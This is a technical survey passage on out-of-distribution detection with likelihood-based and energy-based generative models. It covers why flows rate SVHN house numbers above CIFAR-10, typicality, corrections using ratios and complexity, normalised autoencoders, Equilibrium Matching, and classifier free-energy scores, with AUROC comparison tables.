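Likelihood models share many of the failures of minimum energy, even though they are normalised. Their densities must integrate to 1, so they can't rate every input as likely. Energy-only training never computes the partition function, but that omission doesn't seem to fully explain the failures the two approaches share.

### What likelihood models compute

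A normalising flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a latent z with the same number of dimensions. The latents are meant to follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. The log-likelihood of an image is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For a standard normal p_z, the first term is −½||f(x)||² plus a constant, so a flow also has an energy. Computing it requires no search for z, because each image has exactly one latent.

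An autoregressive model predicts pixels one at a time, each given the earlier ones, and multiplies their probabilities. Each prediction is easy to normalise because this takes a sum over only 256 brightness levels, and the product is then normalised too.

A variational autoencoder computes a lower bound on log p(x). The bound is a term for reconstruction accuracy minus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution over latents moves away from a fixed prior.

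Training raises the model's density on the data, and because total probability is fixed, the density must decrease elsewhere. This makes low likelihood a plausible OOD score, but normalisation alone doesn't determine where the density decreases.

### House numbers more likely than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. The average negative log-likelihood was 3.464 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for the SVHN images, where lower means more likely. With 3,072 values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

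A Glow trained on FashionMNIST likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes (1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits means higher likelihood). An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped either. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same paradox.

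The reverse doesn't happen: a Glow trained on SVHN does not prefer CIFAR-10. The plain autoencoder discussed earlier had the same asymmetry.

To explain the result, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the mean of the data. If two datasets share a mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods depends on their covariances, as in the formula for average energy. For a Glow with a constant volume term, the approximation uses only the pixel variances. Summed over the image, these are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels of SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. Because SVHN's variances are smaller (in their words, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10), the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model learns. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood, as the approximation predicts.

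Correlations between pixels matter too, so variance can't be the whole explanation. Under a normal distribution fitted to the earlier pair of pixels, with variance 2.125 and covariance 1.875, the training data have an average energy of 1. New data with variance 1 in each pixel and no correlation have an average energy of about 2.1, so they are less likely despite their smaller variances.

### Local correlations and simple images

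Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the problem to the layers of the flow. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the others:

x ← (x + t) · exp(s).

The layer's volume term is the sum of the s values. A large s raises this term, but it also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which lowers the latent term. The likelihood is therefore highest when the layer can predict the changed pixels accurately from the unchanged ones.

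In a checkerboard arrangement, every changed pixel has unchanged neighbours, and neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any image. A flow trained on images of clothes predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. Splitting the image into top and bottom halves didn't prevent this, because early layers encoded information about one half in the other, and later layers used it.

A normalised model can also assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density matches it on the training images and is as high as desired on the unfamiliar ones. This is possible because the peaks at the unfamiliar images can be narrow enough to contain little probability. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and the optimiser determine which kind the model learns. Energy-only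 training depends on the architecture in a similar way.

Limiting capacity helped here too. When Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute s and t, a flow trained on clothes gave digits a lower likelihood than clothes. But a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Replacing pixels with features from an ImageNet classifier helped more. Flows trained on features of faces or house numbers reached AUROCs close to 1, although a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 against SVHN. The classifier had learned from labelled photographs that the flow never saw, so this no longer tests likelihood training alone.

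Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared each image's likelihood with its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9 across the pooled datasets. A compressor never trained on CIFAR-10 would therefore rank the images in nearly the same order.

### Typical inputs are not the most likely ones

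A standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but its samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d. The squared distance from the origin is a sum of d squared normal variables, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 3,072, the distance has a mean of about 55.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples almost never fall there.

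Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers have high likelihood for the same reason. Their test flags a batch of M inputs when

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε,

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. They set ε by repeatedly drawing batches from validation data. The test is a two-sided threshold on likelihood, with the same limits as the one discussed for minimum energy. As they acknowledge, *WAIC, but Why?* also considered typicality but concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

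Minimum energy has the same problem. In a linear model with 3,072 dimensions whose covariance matches the data, the energies of familiar images cluster around 1,536, far above the mean image's energy of zero.

Nonlinear models can give the mean a high energy, but they still give low energies to other atypical inputs. Suppose the training images are points on a curve plus noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each of the 3,072 dimensions, which puts them about 2.8 units from the curve. If the energy is the squared distance to the curve, an image exactly on the curve has zero energy, although practically no training image lies there. Removing the noise from a familiar image would therefore make it score as more familiar than any real one.

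### The same ranking in the linear case

For a fixed linear model, normalising does not change the ranking of inputs or any AUROC, because the log-determinant term derived earlier is the same for every input. In the two-pixel model with weights that match the data's variance, this term and the remaining constant add about 1.84 to every energy. The negative log-likelihood is therefore 2.84 for the image (2, 0.5), which has an energy of 1, and 5,001.84 for (200, 0), which has an energy of 5,000.

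Any advantage of minimum energy must therefore come from different learned weights or from a nonlinear model. In the linear model with one latent direction and no limit on the weights, energy-only training ends up ranking images by the right pixel alone. Maximum likelihood learns the true density. The table gives the AUROC of each method for normally distributed pixels.

| Shift | True likelihood | Energy-only training |
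|---|---|---|
| Swap the two pixels | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Double the left pixel's contrast | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Halve the contrast of both pixels | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Even a perfect density is not the best score for detecting swapped pixels, because part of the density depends on the left pixel, which varies less after the swap and so makes the swapped images look more normal. Energy-only training happens to produce a score that ignores the left pixel, which helps detect the swap but makes it harder to detect a doubling of that pixel's contrast.

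### When the volume term varies

In a nonlinear model, the log-determinant can differ between inputs. Let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of E(x, z) with respect to z at the best latent, which measures how quickly the energy rises around it. Approximating the integral over z by a normal curve around the best latent gives

−log p(x) ≈ E*(x) + ½ log det H(x) + constant.

If a wide range of latents explains an input almost equally well, the determinant is small and the likelihood is higher than the minimum energy alone would suggest. The two scores can then rank inputs differently.

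Nalisnick and colleagues measured something similar in 2018 by separating the two terms of Glow's likelihood. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, which is the correct order, but adding the volume term reversed it. Leaving out the volume term would have improved this ranking.

It isn't a general remedy, though. They also trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, so its latent energy and likelihood rank images identically. House numbers still had higher likelihoods. A flow also can't be trained on its latent energy alone, because shrinking every f(x) towards zero would push every image's energy towards the minimum.

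### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that an input's density depends on how we record it as well as on how unusual it is. Suppose a pixel's brightness b lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2b, so bright values have the highest density. A camera could store b² or b⁴ instead without losing any information. The density of b² is 1 everywhere, while the density of b⁴ is 1/(2b²), which is highest for dark values.

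An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by how much it stretches space there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change can give every input any density we choose. In two or more dimensions, a change can even swap the densities of a normal and an unusual input without changing the overall distribution. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and capacity, a detector's decisions should not depend on the coordinates. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle.

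Unlike a density, a trained energy can be converted to new coordinates without a stretching factor, so each input keeps its energy and the ranking stays the same. Training a new model in the new coordinates can change the ranking, however, because squared error depends on the units.

If we multiply the right pixel by 10 in the two-pixel data, its variance becomes 25, while the left pixel's is 4. A model with one latent direction then covers the right pixel and leaves the left one as the residual. Minimum energy's AUROC for swapped pixels falls from 0.84 to 0.16. The true density changes only by a constant factor, so its AUROC stays at 0.76. Minimum energy can therefore be more sensitive than likelihood to a change of units.

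Energy-only training can collapse when capacity is unlimited, so the principle's ideal case also has no useful counterpart there. The units and the limits on capacity help define what counts as an unusual input. Le Lan and Dinh ask for such assumptions to be explicit, but acknowledge that people rarely choose input features to mislead a detector.

### Ratios and other repairs

Le Lan and Dinh favour scores that divide the density by a second, background density. The stretching factor appears in both densities, so it cancels. The choice of background density also specifies what the detector should look for. In the two-pixel example, the ratio of the original density to the density of swapped images detects swapped images with an AUROC of 0.94, better than either score in the table. For images with doubled left-pixel contrast, its AUROC is only about 0.30.

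A second model trained on corrupted images, which keep general statistics but lose much of their content, can provide a background density. Serrà and colleagues use a lossless compressor instead. Their score is the negative log-likelihood minus the compressed size, both in bits per dimension. If a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, it scores −1. A simpler unfamiliar image that takes 2.4 and 2.9 bits scores −0.5, so it counts as more unusual despite its higher likelihood.

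The table shows their AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and the autoregressive PixelCNN++.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
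| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works well for house numbers but much less well for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution data, and Glow's corrected score separates these from familiar test images with an AUROC of 0.618 (last row). Part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect memorisation. PixelCNN++ shows almost no memorisation, and it barely detects CIFAR-100.

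*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity also dominates the likelihoods of diffusion models, especially the contributions from low noise levels. It corrects for complexity with another likelihood ratio.

Likelihood regret measures how much an input's likelihood would rise if the model were fitted to that input alone. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) proposed it in *Likelihood Regret* after finding that many earlier corrections to the likelihood failed on variational autoencoders. They reported that it gave the best overall results on these models. If the fitting changes only the latents, regret resembles the drop in energy during inference in a predictive coding network.

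### Work from 2025 and 2026

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, still presents density estimation as the best method in theory, because unfamiliar inputs should have zero density. That holds if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap, but in the two-pixel example they do, and the true density is not the best score. Valdenegro-Toro also notes that likelihood ratios require finding and modelling the right background statistics, and considers OOD detection unsolved.

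In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) asked whether likelihood models need full training to detect out-of-distribution images. Their main score takes the gradient of an image's log-likelihood with respect to the weights in each layer of a Glow model, and compares its size with the usual range for familiar images. A change of input coordinates doesn't affect these gradients, because the factor by which it rescales the likelihood doesn't depend on the weights.

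Partly trained models often did as well as fully trained ones or better. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.865 after 100 passes through the training data and 0.819 after 250. For a model trained on SVHN and tested against faces, it was 0.985 after 10 passes and 0.938 after 250. But for a model trained on small ImageNet photographs and tested against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.895 after 40 passes to 0.999 after 250.

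Montazeran and Köthe suggest that detection relies mainly on low-level features such as texture and colour, which models learn early. The best stopping point varied between datasets, and without unfamiliar examples it is hard to know when to stop. Plain likelihood showed a similar decline in one comparison. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against traffic signs fell from 0.631 after 50 passes to 0.550 after full training.

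The several layers of latents in a hierarchical variational autoencoder are meant to separate low-level detail from content. One likelihood-ratio score compares the usual lower bound with a bound that takes some layers' latents from the prior instead of the image. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, studied how the sizes of three latent layers affect this score. They kept the total number of latents roughly fixed and made each layer a constant fraction of the size of the one below.

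The best fraction was 0.75 for FashionMNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. For each training set, the same fraction was best against nearly all the unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that the choice depends more on the familiar data than on the unfamiliar data. But Williamson and colleagues found these fractions by testing on unfamiliar images, and they compared their models only with other hierarchical autoencoders.

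## What do contrastive and other training methods add?

Contrastive training prevents collapse by raising the energy of samples other than the data, but how well the energy detects unfamiliar images depends on which samples are used. In several recent energy models trained on CIFAR-10, energy distinguishes house numbers from CIFAR-10 images barely better than chance, or worse. The normalised autoencoder does much better because its training finds images that the model reconstructs well but should not, and raises their energy.

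### The term that energy-only training omits

Energy-only training leaves out the log Z term that maximum likelihood adds to the average energy of the data. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights,

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx = −∫ p(x) ∇E(x) dx.

The last integral is the average of ∇E over samples from the model, so the gradient of the whole loss is

(average of ∇E over the data) − (average of ∇E over the model's samples).

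Energy-only training keeps the data average and omits the other one, which raises the energy of the model's samples.

Suppose the energy is ½ax², with one weight a, and the data have mean 0 and variance 4. The derivative of the energy with respect to a is x²/2, which averages 2 over the data. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1/a, so the average over its samples is 1/(2a). The training gradient is the data average minus the sample average. At a = 1 it is 1.5, so a falls, and at a = 0.1 it is −3, so a rises. The gradient is zero at a = 0.25, where the model's variance matches the data's. Without the sample average, the gradient is always 2, so a keeps falling and the energy goes flat.

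Das and colleagues show that, in general, a small change δE in the energy function changes the loss by ∫ (p_data(x) − p_model(x)) δE(x) dx. At a minimum this must be zero for every possible δE, so the two densities must be equal. A fully flexible energy function trained this way is therefore the negative log-density plus a constant, so it shares the weaknesses of likelihood as an OOD score.

The difficulty is getting samples from the model. The usual method, Langevin dynamics, repeatedly moves an image a small step downhill in energy and adds random noise:

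x ← x − λ∇ₓE(x) + σ · noise.

For small steps, this samples from the model if σ² = 2λ. People often tune λ and σ separately, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of σ²/(2λ). With λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, for example, the temperature is 1/80. The samples then gather in the lowest-energy regions, and training raises energy mainly there.

### Contrastive divergence, noise-contrastive estimation and score matching

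Contrastive divergence starts each sampling chain at a training image and runs it for only a few steps, sometimes just one. This saves computation, but the samples stay close to the data, so low-energy regions far away can remain after training. A persistent version continues the chains from one weight update to the next. Yoon and colleagues explain that these chains can become correlated and cover only some of the low-energy regions. Some chains can be restarted from noise, but if they are short, the model may learn to move samples from noise to data instead of learning the data's density.

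Noise-contrastive estimation replaces the chains with a classification task. It mixes the data with equally many samples from a noise distribution whose density q(x) is known, and trains −E(x) − c − log q(x) as the log-odds that x is real. The constant c is also trained and takes the place of log Z. The best classifier has E(x) + c = −log p_data(x). This needs little computation, but the noise must resemble the data. If the noise is independent random pixels, a network can distinguish photographs from it by their smoothness and may learn little else. Elflein and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it requires a noise distribution close to the data.

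Score matching fits the slope of the energy, which doesn't depend on Z. It minimises the data average of ½||∇ₓE||² − ΔE, where ΔE is the sum of the energy's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. In the one-weight example this average is 2a² − a, which is lowest at a = 0.25, as with maximum likelihood. The objective is 0 for a flat energy and −0.125 for the correct one, so minimising it doesn't make the energy collapse to a flat one.

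Score matching uses second derivatives of the energy, which take a lot of computation for images. Sliced score matching reduces this by measuring curvature only along random directions, while denoising score matching trains the energy's slope to predict noise added to the data. Chand and Jacob (2026) point out in *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)* that the denoising version still backpropagates through the energy to get its slope, and that its training signal is noisy. Like contrastive divergence, score matching can miss low-energy regions far from the data, because it constrains the energy only at or near the data.

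### The normalised autoencoder

A plain autoencoder can reconstruct images unlike anything in its training data. Yoon and colleagues address this by treating the reconstruction error as an energy and training it by maximum likelihood. Their method finds the contrast samples as follows:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder to reconstruct the data.
2. Pick a random latent z and run Langevin dynamics on z, using the reconstruction error of the decoded image as the energy.
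3. Decode the result and run Langevin dynamics on the pixels of that image.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the error on training images and raise it on the images from step 3.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat throughout the main training. An extra penalty on the squared energy of the contrast samples keeps that energy from growing without limit.

The main innovation is the search in latent space. An autoencoder usually reconstructs images well if they are close to what its decoder can produce, so the images it wrongly accepts are likely to be near the decoder's outputs. Chains that start from training images or pixel noise may never reach those images.

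The two-pixel data show what normalisation changes. A plain linear autoencoder with one latent copies the left pixel exactly, so (200, 0) has zero error. For the linear normalised autoencoder, Yoon and colleagues show that the density is normal and that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood matches its covariance to the data's. At a temperature of 0.5, this means reproducing only three quarters of the left pixel and none of the right:

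E(x) = (x_L/4)² + x_R².

The average error on the training data rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.5, but extreme images now stand out. The image (200, 0), for example, has an error of 2,500.

On held-out MNIST digits, the average AUROC rose from 0.677 for the plain autoencoder to 0.955. For the digit 1, it rose from 0.131 to 0.919. The choice of contrast samples accounted for nearly all of the gain, since the same autoencoder averaged 0.679 with contrastive divergence and 0.682 with persistent contrastive divergence. All three training methods used the same sampling settings, which may suit some starting points better than others.

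The improvement was also large for photographs. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 0.963 for plain grey images, from 0.175 to 0.920 for house numbers and from 0.655 to 0.887 for faces. Yoon and colleagues chose settings using separate unfamiliar images (padded MNIST digits in this case), so the results relied partly on data from outside the training set. Each weight update also requires two sampling chains, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the method needed the initial autoencoder training to work well.

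### Checking the energy against a known density

In August 2026, Das and colleagues tested whether a normalised autoencoder's energy is a negative log-density. They trained one on 500,000 points from two round clusters in a plane, whose true density they could compute. The autoencoder had three latents for two coordinates, enough for a plain autoencoder to copy every input. They also made the temperature trainable.

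Across a grid covering the plane, the learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979. A classifier trained to distinguish the model's samples from real data reached an AUROC of only 0.536. But the errors grew with distance from the clusters, and most unfamiliar inputs would lie far from them. Ranking inputs requires less accuracy than estimating their density, so the energy may still be a good OOD score there.

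A Bayesian version estimates the uncertainty of each energy. It replaces the fixed weights of the decoder's last layer with a distribution, draws 100 sets of weights and measures how much the energy varies across them. The uncertainty was small near the data and larger where data was sparse.

The true density of real particle-collision data is unknown, so the team tested the energies indirectly with two normalised autoencoders, each trained on a different class of particle spray. If both energies are negative log-densities, the difference between them should equal the log of the density ratio, apart from a constant. A classifier trained on both classes estimates the same ratio, and the two estimates approximately agreed. This supports interpreting the energies as negative log-densities, but the test used sprays from the two training classes, not unfamiliar inputs.

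### Mixed results across training methods

In early tests, a contrastive energy model detected out-of-distribution images better than the likelihood models PixelCNN++ and Glow, but not well. Du and Mordatch's *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reported an AUROC of 0.63 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.32 for PixelCNN++ and 0.24 for Glow. For textures, the energy model scored 0.48, compared with 0.33 and 0.27. Yoon and colleagues got only 0.371 on house numbers when they tested the same kind of model.

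Elflein and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2021, using two tabular datasets as well as FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained energy models with contrastive divergence, sliced score matching and VERA, which trains a second network to supply the contrast samples. They measured average precision, which depends on the proportion of familiar inputs in the test, so it isn't comparable with AUROC.

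Average precision was 11.9% higher with contrastive divergence than with normalising flows, 4.3% higher with VERA and 4.3% lower with score matching. The study concluded that energy models had no consistent advantage. Individual results also varied widely between runs. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, contrastive divergence averaged 61 out of 100, with a spread of 25 points.

Training with labels improved detection overall, but not in every case. Adding a classification loss improved detection of other real datasets by about 30% on average. The gain was 34% to 51% on FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the effect ranged from an 11% loss to a 7% gain. Detection of artificial inputs such as noise got worse by about 12% on average. Training the energy on a classifier's internal features was more reliable, improving detection of real datasets by 54% on average with no average loss on artificial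 inputs. Narrower internal layers also helped, as described earlier.

These experiments used small networks and are now five years old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) followed two training runs of a classifier that also learns an energy for its inputs. Images of house numbers had higher average energy than CIFAR-10 images at some checkpoints and lower at others. The best-known claim for these models, that they consistently assign higher likelihood to images like their training data, is based on single runs.

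### Learning the slope towards noise

*Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) avoids sampling chains by training on mixtures of images and noise. Each mixture is γx + (1 − γ)ε, where x is an image, ε is random noise and γ lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture but not γ, and learns to output c(γ)(ε − x). This vector points from the image towards the noise, and c(γ) shrinks it to zero as the mixture approaches the clean image.

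In the version with an explicit energy, the network defines the energy as a single number, and training fits its gradient to the arrows. Energy therefore rises from the data towards noise. But house numbers and plain grey images don't lie between photographs and noise, so training does little to control their energy.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Wang and Du report AUROCs of 0.55 for house numbers, 0.49 for textures and 1.00 for constant images. The average, 0.68, was higher than for earlier models, but the constant images account for almost all of its margin above chance (0.5).

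Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026), in *Give Me a Brake!*, could not reproduce the perfect score. They trained two explicit-energy models and got 0.31 on constant images with a transformer and 0.29 with a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. The 2025 paper doesn't specify how its constant images were made, so the test sets may differ. The lower scores are consistent with how energy models tend to assign low energy to plain images.

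They also explain why an explicit energy fits the arrows poorly. Many values of γ could have produced the same mixture, so the best output is an average of arrows, weighted by how plausible each γ is. The arrows for any fixed γ are the gradient of some function, but the weights change from place to place, so the weighted average can circulate around a point, which the gradient of an energy cannot do.

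Wang and Du argue that, with perfect training in high dimensions, real images are approximately minima of the energy. But Querol and colleagues found that the explicit energy was steep near real ImageNet images, with a slope six to eight times as large as the arrows in the other versions. Images generated by descending the energy also got worse with extra steps, which suggests that the energy keeps falling past the real data.

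Their remedy multiplies the energy's gradient by a positive gain, which the network also learns. The gain falls close to zero near the data, which slows the descent but doesn't stop it, so with enough steps the energy still drops below that of a typical real image. The gain also roughly estimates how noisy an input is, and can itself serve as an OOD score.

### Energy, slope and displacement

*Energy Generative Modeling* (Wang, Xue and Dixon, 2026) compares three OOD scores from a single model. The paper mainly analyses sampling, using Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving that a system settles down. The OOD test used an existing CIFAR-10 model trained by Energy Matching, which learns a path from noise to data and then refines the energy near the data with contrast samples. The three scores were the image's energy, the size of the energy's gradient at the image, and how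 far the image moved in 30 steps of gradient descent.

The table shows AUROCs for these scores and for the Equilibrium Matching models, always with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Model and source | Score | House numbers | Textures | Constant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium Matching, Wang and Du | Energy | 0.55 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Same method, transformer, Querol and colleagues | Energy | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
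| | Gradient size | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Same method, U-Net, Querol and colleagues | Energy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| | Gradient size | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| With learned gain, transformer, Querol and colleagues | Gain | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| With learned gain, U-Net, Querol and colleagues | Gain | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Energy Matching, Wang and colleagues | Energy | 0.303 | 0.533 | – |
| | Gradient size | 0.885 | 0.641 | – |
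| | Displacement | 0.218 | 0.301 | – |

In the Energy Matching model, house numbers usually had lower energy than familiar images but larger gradients, so gradient size can contain information that the energy itself doesn't. With the Equilibrium Matching transformer, however, gradient size performed at chance or slightly worse. The gain also did much better with the U-Net than with the transformer. Querol and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be random.

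House numbers have steep gradients but move less than familiar images, which can happen if they lie near the bottom of a narrow valley. For example, with an energy of 50x², an input at x = 0.1 has a gradient of 10 but is only 0.1 from the minimum. With an energy of ½x², an input at x = 1 has a gradient of 1 and can move ten times as far.

Unlike the energy of a trained model, gradient size depends on the units of the input. Multiplying a pixel's values by 10 makes the energy's slope along that pixel ten times smaller, which can change how inputs rank by gradient size.

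### Training an energy model and an autoencoder together

Zemouri (2026), in *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, trains an energy network alongside a separate autoencoder. The energy loss is

(average energy of data) − (average energy of contrast samples) + α · (average squared energies).

About 95% of the contrast samples start from a buffer of earlier samples and the rest from noise. Each goes through ten Langevin steps, then the autoencoder, then ten more Langevin steps. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct samples from this process while keeping the energy of its output low. This autoencoder only helps to find contrast samples, whereas the normalised autoencoder uses its own reconstruction error as the energy.

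With MNIST as the familiar data, the reported AUROCs range from 0.968 to 0.984, and FPR95 from 15.75% to 1.21%. These are the best values reached during training, so they overstate what a user would get without unfamiliar images to help choose a checkpoint. Zemouri doesn't name the unfamiliar dataset, which makes the numbers hard to compare with other results.

The study included 13 training runs and tried several ways of choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the one with the largest energy gap between training images and contrast samples gave the worst generated images, in some cases with several digits missing. A large gap can mean that the contrast samples have become too easy to separate from the data, and it doesn't show how the energy treats other unfamiliar images.

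### Reading a density from an encoder

Some models learn features without defining an energy for a single image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) train an encoder so that the features of one altered version of an image predict those of another. A regularising term keeps the features spread out. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Embeddings* that this term also forces the encoder to learn about the density of the data.

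In one dimension, if an encoder spreads the data evenly, we can read the data's density from how much the encoder stretches its input. Suppose b lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2b, so large values are more common. To spread the data evenly, the encoder has to stretch the crowded part of the range. The function f(b) = b² does this, and its slope is 2b, which equals the density.

For images, the Jacobian J(x) describes this stretching. It is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and its nonzero singular values σ_k are the stretching factors along different directions. The proposed score is

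JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σ_k(J(x)),

with higher values for more probable images, so its negative acts as an energy. The theory assumes that training has fully succeeded and that the features follow a normal distribution. If several inputs share the same features, the encoder can stretch one of them more and another less without changing the distribution of features, so the density of each is uncertain.

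On artificial data with 64 to 512 dimensions, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. Balestriero and colleagues also scored 5,000 images from each of several datasets using pretrained encoders. MNIST digits and galaxy images had lower scores than ImageNet photographs, most clearly with encoders trained on larger datasets. This is encouraging because pixel likelihoods are often higher for simple images such as digits. But Balestriero and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the score separates individual images.

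The theory also implies little about inputs outside the training distribution. If the encoder in the example continues as b² beyond 1, its slope at b = 2 is 4, which is higher than anywhere in the data, so the score would rate this impossible value as more probable than any value in the data.

### The methods side by side

The results below are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against house numbers unless the table says otherwise.

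| Method | What it needs | What raises energy off the data | OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-only training (plain autoencoder) | Limited capacity | No direct term; the model can't fit everything | 0.175 (Yoon and colleagues) |
| Contrastive divergence | Short sampling chains | Samples close to the data | Average precision 0.61 (Elflein and colleagues) |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Noise with a known density, similar to the data | The noise samples | No result in these studies |
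| Sliced score matching | Second derivatives along random directions | Slope and curvature at the data | Average precision 0.46 (Elflein and colleagues) |
| Normalised autoencoder | Initial autoencoder training and two chains per update | Images the model wrongly reconstructs | 0.920; held-out digits 0.955 (Yoon and colleagues) |
| Equilibrium Matching with explicit energy | Mixtures of images and noise | A learned slope towards noise | 0.55 to 0.57 (Wang and Du; Querol and colleagues) |
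| Energy Matching | A path from noise to data, then contrast samples | The path far away, contrast samples nearby | Energy 0.303; gradient size 0.885 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Joint energy model and autoencoder | Sampling chains, a buffer and a second network | Buffer samples refined by both networks | MNIST against an unnamed dataset, best checkpoints: 0.968 to 0.984 (Zemouri) |
| JEPA-SCORE | A trained encoder and its Jacobian for each image | No direct term; regularisation spreads the features of the data | Lower scores for digits and galaxies than for ImageNet; no AUROC (Balestriero and colleagues) |

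## Is this the energy score used with image classifiers?

No, but the two are related. The best-known energy score for OOD detection comes from an ordinary image classifier, which doesn't search for a latent variable or reconstruct its input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* proposed it in 2020 as a replacement for softmax confidence.

### Three scores from the same outputs

A classifier gives each class a number, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities by dividing exp(f_y) by the sum of exp(f_i) over all classes. The 2020 paper takes −f_y as the energy of an image paired with label y, so the label plays the part of the latent variable. The score is the free energy over labels:

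F(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_i/T).

The paper recommends T = 1 because higher temperatures made detection worse. The minimum-energy version is the limit as T falls to zero. It equals minus the largest logit, and researchers call it the max logit score.

| Logits | Minimum energy | Free energy, T = 1 | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | −8 | −8.001 | 0.999 |
| (3, 3, 3) | −3 | −4.10 | 0.333 |
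| (3, −4, −5) | −3 | −3.001 | 0.999 |

The last row has the same logits as the first row, each reduced by 5. Both energies rise by 5, but the softmax confidence stays the same. The 2020 paper gives a real example, in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on an image of a house number, while the free energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The second and third rows have the same minimum energy, but the free energy rates (3, 3, 3) as more familiar, even though the classifier can't choose between the classes. In general, at T = 1,

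F(x) = −(largest logit) + log(softmax confidence),

so for a given largest logit, an undecided classifier produces a lower free energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that this second term has opposite signs in the energy and softmax scores. Which score had the lowest FPR95 depended on the network: softmax for a ResNet-50d, free energy for MobileNetV3 and max logit for a Swin Transformer.

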